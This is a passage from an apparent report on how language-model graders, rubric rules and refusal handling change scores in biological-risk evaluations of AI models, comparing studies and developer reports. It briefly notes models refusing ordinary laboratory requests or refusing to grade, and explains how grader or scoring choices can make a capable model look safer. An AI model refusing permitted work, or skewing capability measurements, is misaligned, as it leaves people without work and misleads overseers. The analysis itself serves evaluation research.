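The careful grader shrinks a true gap of 20 points to 18, and the lenient grader shrinks it to 14. The better model still scores higher if the same grader marks both. Statisticians call the fraction of the gap that remains Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an argument for choosing graders by it. If different graders mark the two models, the order can change. A model with a true rate of 58% would score 57% with the careful grader, while a weaker model with a true rate of 50% would score 60% with the lenient one.

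In this equation, a grader's bias toward its own model family appears as a difference in error rates. A grader that passes 25% of its own family's bad answers and 5% of a rival's would give its own family's model 60% and an equally good rival 50%. Someone who knows the error rates can calculate the true pass rate from the score. A later section covers this correction and its problems.

### Do people get a fair mark?

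A grader may not be equally lenient to human experts and to models. Experts short of time may omit steps they find obvious, while models tend to spell everything out. AISI's grader also marked down valid methods that were missing from its rubric, so an expert with an unusual but reliable routine could lose points.

There is little direct evidence on whether model graders are harsher on people than on models. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) compares model graders with teaching assistants on students' work in a bioinformatics course. It suggests that hard questions cause grading problems because students' answers vary too much for anyone to write all the scoring rules in advance. The same problem could plausibly affect expert baselines, but a study of students' work cannot show whether graders treat people more harshly than models.

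Developers can at least give human experts and models the same questions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the experts who took TroubleshootingBench answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI tested its models on the same 52 questions. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI compares Beam's 37.9% with a score of 14%, which SecureBio says is above the average for biologists with PhDs. A jury of three language models marked Beam's answers but probably not the biologists', because the 14% comes from SecureBio's own evaluation.

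If Beam's true score were 14% and the jury passed 95% of good answers, the equation above implies that the jury would have to pass about 29% of bad answers to produce a score of 37.9%. A majority vote of three models may well be stricter than that, and Beam probably is better than the biologists on this test. A figure for the jury's agreement with experts would help settle the question, but Reflection AI doesn't give one.

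### Answers written with AI help

A further problem in uplift studies is that one group's answers may contain text from a language model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Some novices could use several leading models and others only the internet. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

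The novices with AI wrote responses that were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many of these responses included text taken from the models. If a model grader gives higher scores for that style or for length, the higher scores will look like uplift. The novices used models from several families, with Gemini 2.5 Pro handling about a third of the messages, so even a grader from a single family could have favoured some of the AI-assisted answers.

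Most of the study's tests avoid this problem because they have fixed answers. The exceptions are World-Class Biology and a long virology task scored with a rubric, and the paper does not identify who or what graded the written answers. On the virology task, the AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Any preference for AI text therefore did not create an apparent uplift on that task, though it could have hidden a larger deficit for the AI group.

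The comparison between people and models on the virology task has a clearer flaw. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part, so they marked people on seven criteria and models on ten. If the criteria had equal weights, a person who met all seven would have scored 100%, while a model that met the same seven would have scored 70%. Zhang and colleagues say a fair comparison would require re-marking the models' answers on the seven criteria or collecting new data. They also gave people a key paper that the models had to find themselves. They counted refusals as zero, although two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. People with AI scored higher than the average for models alone, but these differences make that result hard to interpret.

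### Which way errors push a safety decision

A grader's mistakes matter most when they change what a developer does. A lenient grader usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. A strict grader makes the model look safer, and the developer may release it with too little protection. If the grader comes from the same model family as the model being tested, any bias toward that model makes it look more dangerous, which is an error on the cautious side.

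Thresholds based on human experts are an exception. If the grader scores the experts' answers too high but the model's accurately, the threshold rises and the model looks safer by comparison.

Epoch AI argues that developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities or test for them too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. It suggests that outside testers may deserve more trust. A strict grader would also lower the reported scores, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Suppose staff check the grades by hand only when a score crosses the threshold. They will remove false passes, but they won't find good answers that were wrongly failed in tests that scored below it.

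### When a developer argues that its model adds little

The direction reverses when a developer argues that its model is safe to release because rivals' models can already do as much. This argument is common for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back once people have downloaded them. Overrating a rival's model makes the case for release stronger. In the invented table above, developer A could make its model look two points weaker than an equally good rival by using B's grader.

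OpenAI made an argument of this kind for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these rivals scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss scored significantly higher than all three. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance the frontier.

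The paper names GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the grader for the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. This makes it more likely that a language model also marked Astra's answers to that test. The paper doesn't name the model that graded the long-form biorisk questions. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, GPT-4o was one of the judges that favoured models from their own family. If it did so here, it made gpt-oss look stronger relative to its rivals, which worked against OpenAI's conclusion. The finding that a rival did about as well on ProtocolQA would then be better supported than it looks.

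OpenAI reasons in the same way about other differences in how it tested the models. It expects most of these differences to favor its own model, so a rival that still scores higher is probably more capable. It also warns that some confidence intervals are several points wide. Its other concern, which even a perfectly fair comparison with rivals would not remove, is that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

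If the grading in Reflection AI's report on Beam is biased, the bias runs in the opposite direction. The company rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models. The jury for World-Class Biology consisted of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. All three are among the models that Reflection AI compares with Beam, and none is from Beam's family. If any of these judges favoured models from its own family, it would raise the rivals' scores and support the company's argument.

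Reflection AI also ran three tests with fixed answers, which give a useful check:

| Test | How answers are marked | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology | Jury of three models | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Exact match | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Exact match | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Exact match | 61.0% | 60.0% |

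Jurors' bias towards models from their own family is unlikely to explain most of the gap between Beam and Kimi K3 on World-Class Biology. Beam trails Kimi K3 by about as much on the molecular biology test, which involved no jurors. Qwen 3.8 Max, which had no model from its family on the jury, also beat Beam on World-Class Biology, with 43.4%. An answer needed two of the three votes, so one juror's bias could change the result only when the other two disagreed. Bias could still affect Beam's rank, because four models, including Beam, scored between 37.5% and 38.2%.

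### An expert-graded trial with very few people

Reflection AI also compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a trial with human participants and no model grader. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, ten with help from Beam and ten with help from Kimi K3. The company hid the models' names from them. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted pass-or-fail items, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order.

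The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant but calls it evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

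One expert using one rubric should be about equally lenient to both groups, so grading is less of a concern than in most model-graded tests. The problem is noise, which a better grader cannot remove. There are so few participants that one talented or persistent person can determine which model looks more dangerous.

The company concludes more broadly that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift directly. The low scores offer some support for the conclusion, because people who score almost nothing with AI cannot have gained many points from it. But the rubric's writers left out several key items so that the rubric itself would not be dangerous, and the participants did no laboratory work. The test may also have been too hard to reveal smaller gains.

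### Are fixed answers the solution?

Epoch AI considers closed-ended tests, which software can mark automatically, the only kind that readers can easily compare across companies and over time. In its June 2025 review, such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For other evaluations, readers rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's test.

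The measurement model supports this view, because a program that checks for an exact match belongs to no model family and is equally strict with every model, provided that all developers use the same program. Scores can still differ if developers prepare the answers differently. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the software treat clear answers as missing. The company removed the sign before scoring all the models. A developer that left it in would have reported lower scores for the same answers.

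One objection to closed-ended tests is that they give comparable scores but measure the wrong thing. When AISI moved to longer tasks, it argued that choosing from a list is a different skill from writing a workable procedure. Reflection AI likewise says that its molecular biology test does not measure whether a model can plan or carry out an experiment. Epoch AI largely agrees. It regards a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but finds a high score hard to interpret because these tests leave out so much of the real world.

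Epoch AI is right about how companies report free-text tests today, but the format is only part of the reason scores are hard to compare. Closed-ended tests come with a common marking scheme, and free-text tests could have one too. Reflection AI's jury marked all 13 models in its comparison on the same 96 written questions. Those scores are easier to compare than ProtocolQA scores from two developers would be if each had used its own grader.

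## How the choice of grader changes the score

If a second company repeated Reflection AI's World-Class Biology comparison with a different grader, it might report higher or lower scores for every model. The new grader might be worse at biology or more lenient by default, or the company might prompt it differently. Chance also affects the scores. A provider can also change the grader model without changing its name, and a grader can refuse to mark hazardous text.

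The evidence for these causes is uneven:

| Source of difference | Measured on biology or chemistry answers? | Measured elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model grades (knowledge and leniency combined) | Yes, both | Yes |
| The grader's knowledge on its own | No | Yes, on general test questions |
| The prompt | Yes, biology | Yes |
| One criterion at a time or all at once | Yes, both | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Chemistry, within a larger comparison | Yes |
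| Variation between runs | Chemistry, for one unusual grader | Yes |
| Silent changes of version | No | No, only noted as a possible cause |
| Refusal to grade | No | No |

### RAND's test of five graders

The broadest comparison that includes biology comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the smaller "mini" version of each, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used four sets of answers that human experts had already marked:

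- PERSUADE: 235 persuasive essays by school students.
- HarmBench: 596 responses by language models to harmful requests.
- BioTAQ: 48 answers about biology techniques, taken from the work of Persaud and colleagues and marked by three biologists with PhDs.
- TwistDNA: 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, each marked from 0 to 6 by one biologist with a PhD.

Only BioTAQ and TwistDNA concern biology, and only BioTAQ consists of ordinary written answers. None of the sets is about chemistry.

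Dev and colleagues compared five grading methods. In the simplest, "single rubric", a language model scores the answer using one prompt that contains the whole rubric. In "metaprompting", a language model first rewrites the rubric to make it clearer and more detailed. "List of items" makes a separate call for each item the answer should contain, scores each item 0 or 1, and adds up the points. "Criteria decomposition" breaks a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and the researchers used it only on the essays and HarmBench. The last method uses DSPy, software that searches for the prompt with the lowest error on artificial graded answers.

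They measured accuracy by the normalised mean absolute error:

error = average of |grader's score − experts' score| ÷ range of the scale.

A grader that is off by one point on every TwistDNA log has an error of 1/6, or about 17%. The measure ignores whether the grader marks too high or too low, which is a drawback when comparing developers. A grader that marks every answer 10 points too high would raise a model's reported score by 10 points. One that marks half the answers 10 points too high and the rest 10 points too low would leave the score unchanged, but both graders have the same error.

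The headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. The baseline graders used the same single-rubric prompt but different models. On TwistDNA, replacing GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, with GPT-4.1 cut the error from 12.9% to 3.8%, which is the 9-point reduction. The reductions of 21 to 25 points are from HarmBench, where the baseline was Prometheus, an older open-weight model trained specifically to grade. The range is therefore better evidence for the effect of grader choice than for the effect of simple prompts, and only its lower end comes from biology.

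The full results for BioTAQ are more useful for comparing methods:

| Grader | Single rubric | List of items | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 18.4% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

When graders get the whole rubric in one prompt, the best and worst are 14 points apart in accuracy. When they mark one item at a time, the gap is 2 points, mostly because Claude 3.5 Haiku improves. Dev and colleagues recommend using the whole rubric by default, since the larger models did slightly better with it and it costs less. Itemised marking looks more useful for comparing developers than that advice suggests, because accuracy depends less on which grader a company uses.

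This reading is tentative because there are only 48 answers and most of the differences in the table are within the margin of error. Two graders could also have the same average error even if one scores too high and the other too low. On TwistDNA, marking by item made all five graders less accurate and didn't bring them much closer together.

### How graders compared with non-experts

Dev and colleagues also asked three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory biology at college, to mark the 48 BioTAQ answers. Their average error was 18.7%. GPT-4.1's was about 5 points lower in the simplest analysis, but after an adjustment for differences between individual markers, the gap was only 1.5 points and not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Three administrative assistants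 marked the essays, and GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs, a statistically significant difference.

GPT-4.1 marked BioTAQ in 16 seconds for about $0.16, while each assistant took four hours and cost $240. But the assistants had little biology training, so matching them is weak evidence that a model can grade expert tests well.

The study is also limited as a guide to current models. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, wrote all the BioTAQ answers, so every grader was probably marking work well below its own level. Dev and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, partly because of cost and partly because their output is harder to reproduce.

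### Two graders on the same laboratory answers

In BenchBench-Protocol, the test by Sivakumar and colleagues, both the grader and the models being graded are much newer. Its 149 tasks come from 96 published protocols, nearly all in biology (one task is about chemical synthesis). The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each criterion separately.

Claude Opus 5's regrading of 20 tasks, mentioned earlier, raised the scores of all nine models. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 7.8), and the interval for each model's increase also excluded zero. These results appear in the appendix, but the main text reports no significant scoring differences between the two graders. That statement may refer to individual verdicts, which agreed exactly 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level on the scale of 0, 1 and 2.

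Two graders can agree on most verdicts and still give clearly different scores if their disagreements mostly go the same way. One level is worth half a criterion's points. If all criteria had equal weight, an average rise of 5.7 points would mean that upgrades exceeded downgrades by about 11% of all verdicts. Since about 19% of verdicts changed, Opus would have raised about 15% and lowered about 4%, so roughly four in five disagreements would have favoured the answer.

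The increase also varied between models:

| Model that wrote the answers | Score from Terra | Score from Opus | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.0% | 65.6% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6% | 54.9% | 7.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.2% | 49.8% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.5% | 51.3% | 4.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5% | 33.0% | 2.5 |

Opus gave its own answers the largest increase, and the section after next discusses whether this is favouritism. Even without Opus's answers, the increases range from 2.5 to 7.3 points, so subtracting one model's score from another's would not fully remove the effect of the grader's leniency.

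Stronger models tended to gain more, whereas leniency helped weak models most in the earlier pass-rate example. Strong models may have gained more because their answers more often came close to meeting a criterion, and Opus gave these full credit where Terra gave half. GLM 5.2 also gave many misformatted responses on the full test, and these scored zero by rule, whichever model graded them.

The ranking hardly changed between graders. Two pairs of models with nearly equal scores swapped places, and Claude Opus 5 stayed first, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.4 points with Terra as the grader and 10.7 with Opus. But if one company had tested Opus with Terra as the grader, and another had tested Sol with Opus as the grader, they would have reported almost the same score, 55.0% for Opus and 54.9% for Sol.

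### What the regrading could not detect

Twenty tasks were enough to detect an average difference of a few points, but too few to show whether the graders differ more in some kinds of laboratory work than in others. The full test covers nine areas, so 20 tasks would give about two per area. A grader that makes a serious mistake on one task in 50 could easily have made none on these 20.

The test is also limited because Terra and Opus are both recent, capable models from leading companies, and they received the same prompt. It therefore provides little evidence of how much scores would differ with an older or cheaper grader, or with another company's instructions. RAND's results suggest that those differences could be larger.

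The test also cannot show which grader was right. Terra may be too strict, Opus may be too lenient, or both may be wrong about the same answers, and only experts could determine which. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of models on pancreatic cancer, is better designed for checking a grader. Two cancer doctors independently marked 424 criteria, and the researchers compared the grader's agreement with each doctor against the doctors' agreement with each other. This comparison is important because a grader cannot be expected to match two experts who disagree.

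Different graders tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two graders that return only the probability of each permitted verdict, using 5,003 verdicts from seven public benchmarks. On essays, dialogues and other answers marked on a scale, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human marks. When one of the probability-based graders, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If the graders' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

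These shared errors make close agreement between two language models weak evidence that either is accurate. This is a problem for STREAM, in which McCaslin and colleagues say that checking one grader against another can sometimes increase confidence in the results.

### Are language models lenient by default?

Language models can grade too leniently or too strictly. AISI's grader was too lenient about the petunia, but in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the three language models gave lower marks than people on six of the seven sets with a graded scale. The researchers suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. A language model that applied the criteria literally would then be stricter than the raters.

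So a grader's leniency probably depends on the criteria and the type of answer as well as the model. A company that measured its grader's leniency on essays could not safely assume the same leniency on laboratory protocols, and a result from protocols might not even hold for troubleshooting questions.

There is less evidence for chemistry. On college chemistry answers, the three language models matched the human verdict on 76.1% to 79.2% of criteria, and the two probability-based graders did so on just over 80%. These graders are about equally accurate, but their average scores could still differ.

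### The prompt and the material in it

In the BioTAQ results, the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the model. The DSPy-tuned prompt raised GPT-4o's error from 13.1% to 28.3% but barely changed GPT-4.1's. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuning fitted the artificial practice answers too closely. On TwistDNA, rewriting the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 3.8% to 13.3% but hardly affected GPT-4.1 mini's. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works for one grader will work for its replacement.

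Studies outside biology also find that prompts matter. *Rubricon* (2026) tested four grader models with two prompts against more than 3,400 expert verdicts, and one prompt generally gave higher agreement. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used seven public benchmarks and three graders with very different prices, and found that the information given to the grader mattered more than the choice of grader. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, which can be good in many different ways, adding a reference summary largely cancelled the benefit of giving the grader the source text.

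If the same holds for biology, a reference answer should help the grader on a troubleshooting question with one main cause, such as the failed PCR. It could make grading less accurate on a protocol task, where the grader might penalise a sound method for differing from the reference. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### One criterion at a time

Many newer tests have the grader judge each criterion separately. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) does this for 750 biology tasks with an average of about 25 criteria each. If every criterion needs its own call to the grader, grading one answer to each task takes 19,020 calls.

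Grading each rubric item in a separate call seems to improve accuracy only for some graders. On BioTAQ, it helped the three weaker models and slightly hurt the two stronger ones. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language models both ways, including on the chemistry answers, and their main conclusions stayed the same. Those conclusions are about how language models compare with probability-based graders, so the average score on any one test could still have moved by a few points. For the OpenAI and Google graders, marking a whole rubric at once cost a little over half as much as marking each item separately.

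### Reasoning effort and repeated runs

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. More reasoning costs more but might catch more mistakes. In the same study, raising the reasoning setting from medium to high roughly doubled the cost of Google's grader without changing the main conclusions. No comparable measurement exists for long biology protocols, where a grader has many more steps to check and extra reasoning could plausibly help more.

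A grader can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Testers often reduce this by setting the model's "temperature" (which controls how random its output is) to zero. Dev and colleagues did so and ran each grader once. But many reasoning models don't allow that setting. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated 82 verdicts with GPT-5.6 Luna, only 71 came out the same. Those answers were not about chemistry, and most were marked on a scale with several levels, which gives more room for small changes. *Rubricon* found GPT-5 mini much steadier, with 97.2% agreement across eight runs. The only figure for chemistry is for Jev, which changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once in five runs.

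Such changes affect the total score less than they affect individual verdicts, because some cancel out. Suppose a test has 108 right-or-wrong questions, the size of ProtocolQA, and each verdict has a 5% chance of changing on a second run, with changes equally likely in either direction. About five verdicts would change, and the score would typically move by about two percentage points. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce this movement further, but it would not reduce the consistent difference between Terra and Opus.

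### Changes behind an unchanged name

Companies update their models, so a name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time. A developer that keeps using the same grader name may therefore be using a different model. Rao and Callison-Burch ran some of their comparisons eight days apart under undated model names, and warn that an update in between could have contributed to the differences. Hosting companies may also run the same open-weight model in slightly different ways. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their DeepSeek grader through a service that sent requests to a changing mix of hosts.

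None of these studies, including the biology ones, measured how much a silent update changes scores. The closest evidence comes from the openly announced change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. With a single rubric, the two models' errors were within about one percentage point of each other on both of RAND's biology sets, but with DSPy's prompts they were 16 points apart on BioTAQ. The harm an update does to grading may therefore depend on the prompt.

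If a system card named the exact dated version of the grader, readers could see when the grader had changed. Companies eventually withdraw old versions, though, so readers could not repeat the grading indefinitely.

### When the grader refuses

A model grader reads the whole answer, which in a test of dangerous biology may be the kind of text it was safety-trained not to engage with. It may then refuse to grade the answer.

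There is little evidence about how often models refuse to grade hazardous answers. RAND's graders had average errors of only about 10% to 15% on HarmBench with a single rubric, so some models can mark harmful material without much trouble. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 requests (7%) in BenchBench-Protocol, which consists of ordinary laboratory work. It was answering questions there and might behave differently as a grader, but if it refuses some harmless requests, it could well refuse to mark some hazardous answers.

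When a grader refuses to mark some answers, the effect on the score depends on how the testers count the refusals. Suppose 60 of 100 answers deserve to pass, and the grader marks accurately but refuses to mark ten of those 60 because they are so detailed. If the testers count the refusals as failures, the model scores 50%. If they leave those answers out, it scores 50 out of 90, or 56%. Both scores are below the correct 60% and make the model look safer than it is.

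Developers may be able to avoid grader refusals by using an internal model with fewer safeguards. Outside testers often can't, so the two groups could get different scores from nominally the same grader. A model card that names the grader should also report how many answers the grader refused to mark and how the testers scored them.

### When the graded model knows more than the grader

Developers usually test their newest and most capable model, so the grader may be weaker than the model it grades. In BenchBench-Protocol, the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2% on the full test, and its grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 45.3% when it answered the same questions. The models being tested could also search the web, while the grader had no tools.

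A grader's own knowledge seems to affect how accurately it marks. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) divided questions from general benchmarks into those each grader could answer correctly and those it could not, then had the grader mark other models' answers. Graders were significantly more accurate on the questions they could answer themselves. The questions covered areas such as school mathematics, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on laboratory protocols.

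A good rubric can replace some of the subject knowledge a grader would otherwise need. For example, a grader needs to know something about PCR to judge whether 54 °C is a sensible annealing temperature, unless the rubric gives an accepted range, such as 53 to 55 °C. Some LifeSciBench criteria give ranges like this for numerical results. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that a detailed, task-specific rubric does more than anything else to make model graders agree with human graders.

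But a rubric covers only what its writer anticipated. Suppose a model's answer to the PCR question meets all five criteria but also recommends adding a large amount of EDTA to protect the DNA. The reaction would fail, because EDTA binds the magnesium that the enzyme needs. No criterion mentions EDTA, so the answer would still score 100%. An expert would spot the mistake at once. A grader model with enough chemistry knowledge might detect it too, but its instructions may not allow it to deduct points.

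A grader may also ignore the rubric. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language models often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The study covers factual question answering, so the finding may not apply to protocols. If it does, it would matter most for tests such as TroubleshootingBench, which is deliberately based on unpublished procedures. The right answer may be a laboratory's own trick, which a grader trained on textbooks would mark wrong.

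### Errors that graders miss

The best evidence on how easily graders overlook a single mistake comes from tests on the work of AI research agents, which search for information and write long reports. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records of such agents' work, inserted one known error into each, and had two people check every pair of original and altered versions. They then asked 14 language models to score the two versions separately. A model passed if it gave the original a higher score.

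The best grader succeeded on 45.7% of errors in reasoning, 54.5% of errors in using tools such as search engines, and 47.5% of errors in final reports. A tie counted as a failure, so rates below 50% don't mean that the grader did worse than a coin toss. In many cases it may have given both versions the same score. Such ties are still a serious weakness in a biology grader, because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise correct protocol.

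Graders did much better when they graded one step or passage at a time. For final reports, with a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. RAND split up the rubric instead and left the answer whole. Grading an answer in parts can miss faults that are visible only in the full text, such as a report that drifts away from the question. In a protocol, two steps could each be reasonable but not work together.

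The rubric helped some graders more than others. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested this way got better at detecting errors in final reports, but weaker models sometimes got worse at detecting errors in the agents' reasoning. Qwen3-32B, looking at one step at a time, found 34.3% of these reasoning errors without a rubric and 21.4% with one. The researchers think weaker models struggle to keep several scoring dimensions separate while reading a long record. Asking graders to write out their reasoning also helped mainly the stronger ones.

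This fits RAND's result on BioTAQ, where Claude 3.5 Haiku graded badly when given a whole rubric at once and much better when given one item at a time. A weak grader may be usable if each question is small and the rubric supplies the facts. It is a poor choice for deciding whether an entire protocol would work, particularly when a more capable model wrote it.

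## How rubric strictness and the treatment of refusals change scores

Even if a grader judged every criterion correctly, testers would still have to decide how to combine the verdicts into a score and how to treat the tested model's refusals. Either choice can change which of two models scores higher.

### Scoring rules

The usual formula, described in the first section, gives partial credit. An answer's score, s, is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, from 0 to 1. Testers can add stricter rules:

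- Required and forbidden criteria: the rubric lists what an answer must contain and what it must not contain. Forbidden content costs points or makes the answer fail.
- Fatal error: the score is s × e, where e is 1 if the answer meets an essential criterion and 0 if it does not. One serious mistake cancels the credit for everything else.
- Pass mark: an answer passes if s reaches a set threshold, and the testers report the percentage of answers that pass.
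- All-or-nothing: an answer passes only if it meets every required criterion and contains nothing forbidden.

Suppose two models write instructions for growing baker's yeast in sterilised broth, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One criterion, letting the hot broth cool before adding the yeast, is essential because the heat would otherwise kill the yeast. Every answer from model X meets nine criteria, but half of its answers omit the cooling step. Every answer from model Y meets seven criteria, always including the cooling step.

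| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.90 | 0.70 | X |
| Fatal error if the cooling step is missing | 0.45 | 0.70 | Y |
| Pass mark of 0.8 | 100% | 0% | X |
| Pass mark of 0.7 | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Pass mark of 0.8, cooling step also required | 50% | 0% | X |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% | Tie |

X leads by 20 points, trails by 25 or leads by 100, although the answers and the grader's verdicts are the same. Weights can have a similar effect. If the cooling step were worth ten points and each other criterion one, Y would lead 84% to 71% under partial credit.

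For a risk test, the fatal-error rule looks closest to what happens in a laboratory, where a plan that kills the yeast is useless however good the rest is. But the rule can understate how much a model helps. Half of X's answers include the cooling step, so someone who asks X several times and can spot the omission could get better instructions than Y ever gives. A novice who asks once would probably do better with Y.

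Partial-credit scoring can be very lenient. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes a robotic system for designing and adapting biology experiments, scores protocols out of 100. Two of the five parts of the score start at 30 and 20 points and lose one to four points for each defect. A protocol with a single faulty step could therefore score 96 even if that step would ruin the experiment, while a fatal-error rule would give it zero.

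A test can also give half credit on a single criterion. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that this middle grade adds ambiguity without better separating good answers from bad ones. A test that grades each criterion yes or no can still give partial credit for the whole answer by adding up the verdicts.

### Average scores and pass rates in LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench, OpenAI's set of 750 biology tasks, measures help with ordinary research rather than risk. It is useful here because Liu and colleagues report both an average score and a pass rate for each of five models. The average score is the share of rubric points a model earned, and the pass rate is the share of tasks on which its answer earned at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's specialised life-science model.

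| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ. In relative terms, GPT-Rosalind's average score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, while its pass rate is 40% higher. Someone who saw only Grok's average score (39.9%) in one company's report and GPT-Rosalind's pass rate (36.1%) in another's might think Grok was the better model.

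OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) explains that both the points earned and the pass rate matter because an answer can be useful without meeting every requirement. GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on 109 tasks that it passed less than 20% of the time. In such cases, according to Liu and colleagues, a model may have missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence, left a calculation incomplete or failed to turn its reasoning into a usable decision. Developers of a risk test would have to decide how much such answers should count, because partial credit treats them as substantial help while a pass mark treats most of them as no help.

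The choice between pass rate and average score also affects how hard a test appears. On 261 of the LifeSciBench tasks, even the best model had a pass rate below 20%, but on 94 of those tasks, the best model's average score was at least 50%. A developer deciding whether a test has become too easy could reach different conclusions from the two measures.

An answer can pass even if its most important part is wrong. In one published example, a model has to sort spots in a sample of cervical cancer tissue into four groups and recommend treatments. The rubric gives 10 of its 76 points for recognising which two groups are tumour. An answer that got this wrong but met every other criterion would score 87% and pass easily. Misidentifying the tumour groups would probably spoil some of the later calculations too, but the scoring rule doesn't require the grader to check whether one error undermines the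 rest of the answer.

Marking can also be stricter for some questions than for others within the same test. GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of tasks with a numerical answer and 24.0% of those that required a biological sequence or structure. OpenAI suggests that stricter marking may partly explain these low pass rates, since a small slip in calculation or formatting can push an answer below the pass mark. It also argues that the failures matter, because scientists often need exact outputs. Both points seem right, so two developers could report different pass rates for equally good models just because one test has more numerical questions.

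### Strict rules and grading mistakes

Strict scoring rules can magnify a grader's mistakes. Suppose an answer meets every criterion, but the grader wrongly fails each one 3% of the time. Under partial credit with equal weights, the answer loses an average of three points out of 100. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it has a 74% chance of passing with ten criteria and a 47% chance with 25, the average in LifeSciBench. This assumes the errors are independent. If they cluster in certain answers, fewer answers will wrongly fail.

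A lenient grader inflates scores less under an all-or-nothing rule, because it passes a bad answer only if it misses every fault. A strict rule combined with an unreliable grader therefore tends to produce low scores, which make a capable model look safer than it is.

With a pass mark, the effect of a grading mistake depends on how close the answer's score is to the threshold. The answer to the PCR question in the first section scored 67%, or 92% when a more lenient grader accepted its vague advice about temperature. With a 70% pass mark, that one verdict would decide whether the answer passed.

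Developers should check a grader against experts using the same measure they report, because a grader could do well on one measure and badly on another. For LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues had independent experts mark a sample of answers and compared the results on both the share of points and the pass-or-fail outcome.

### How demanding each criterion is

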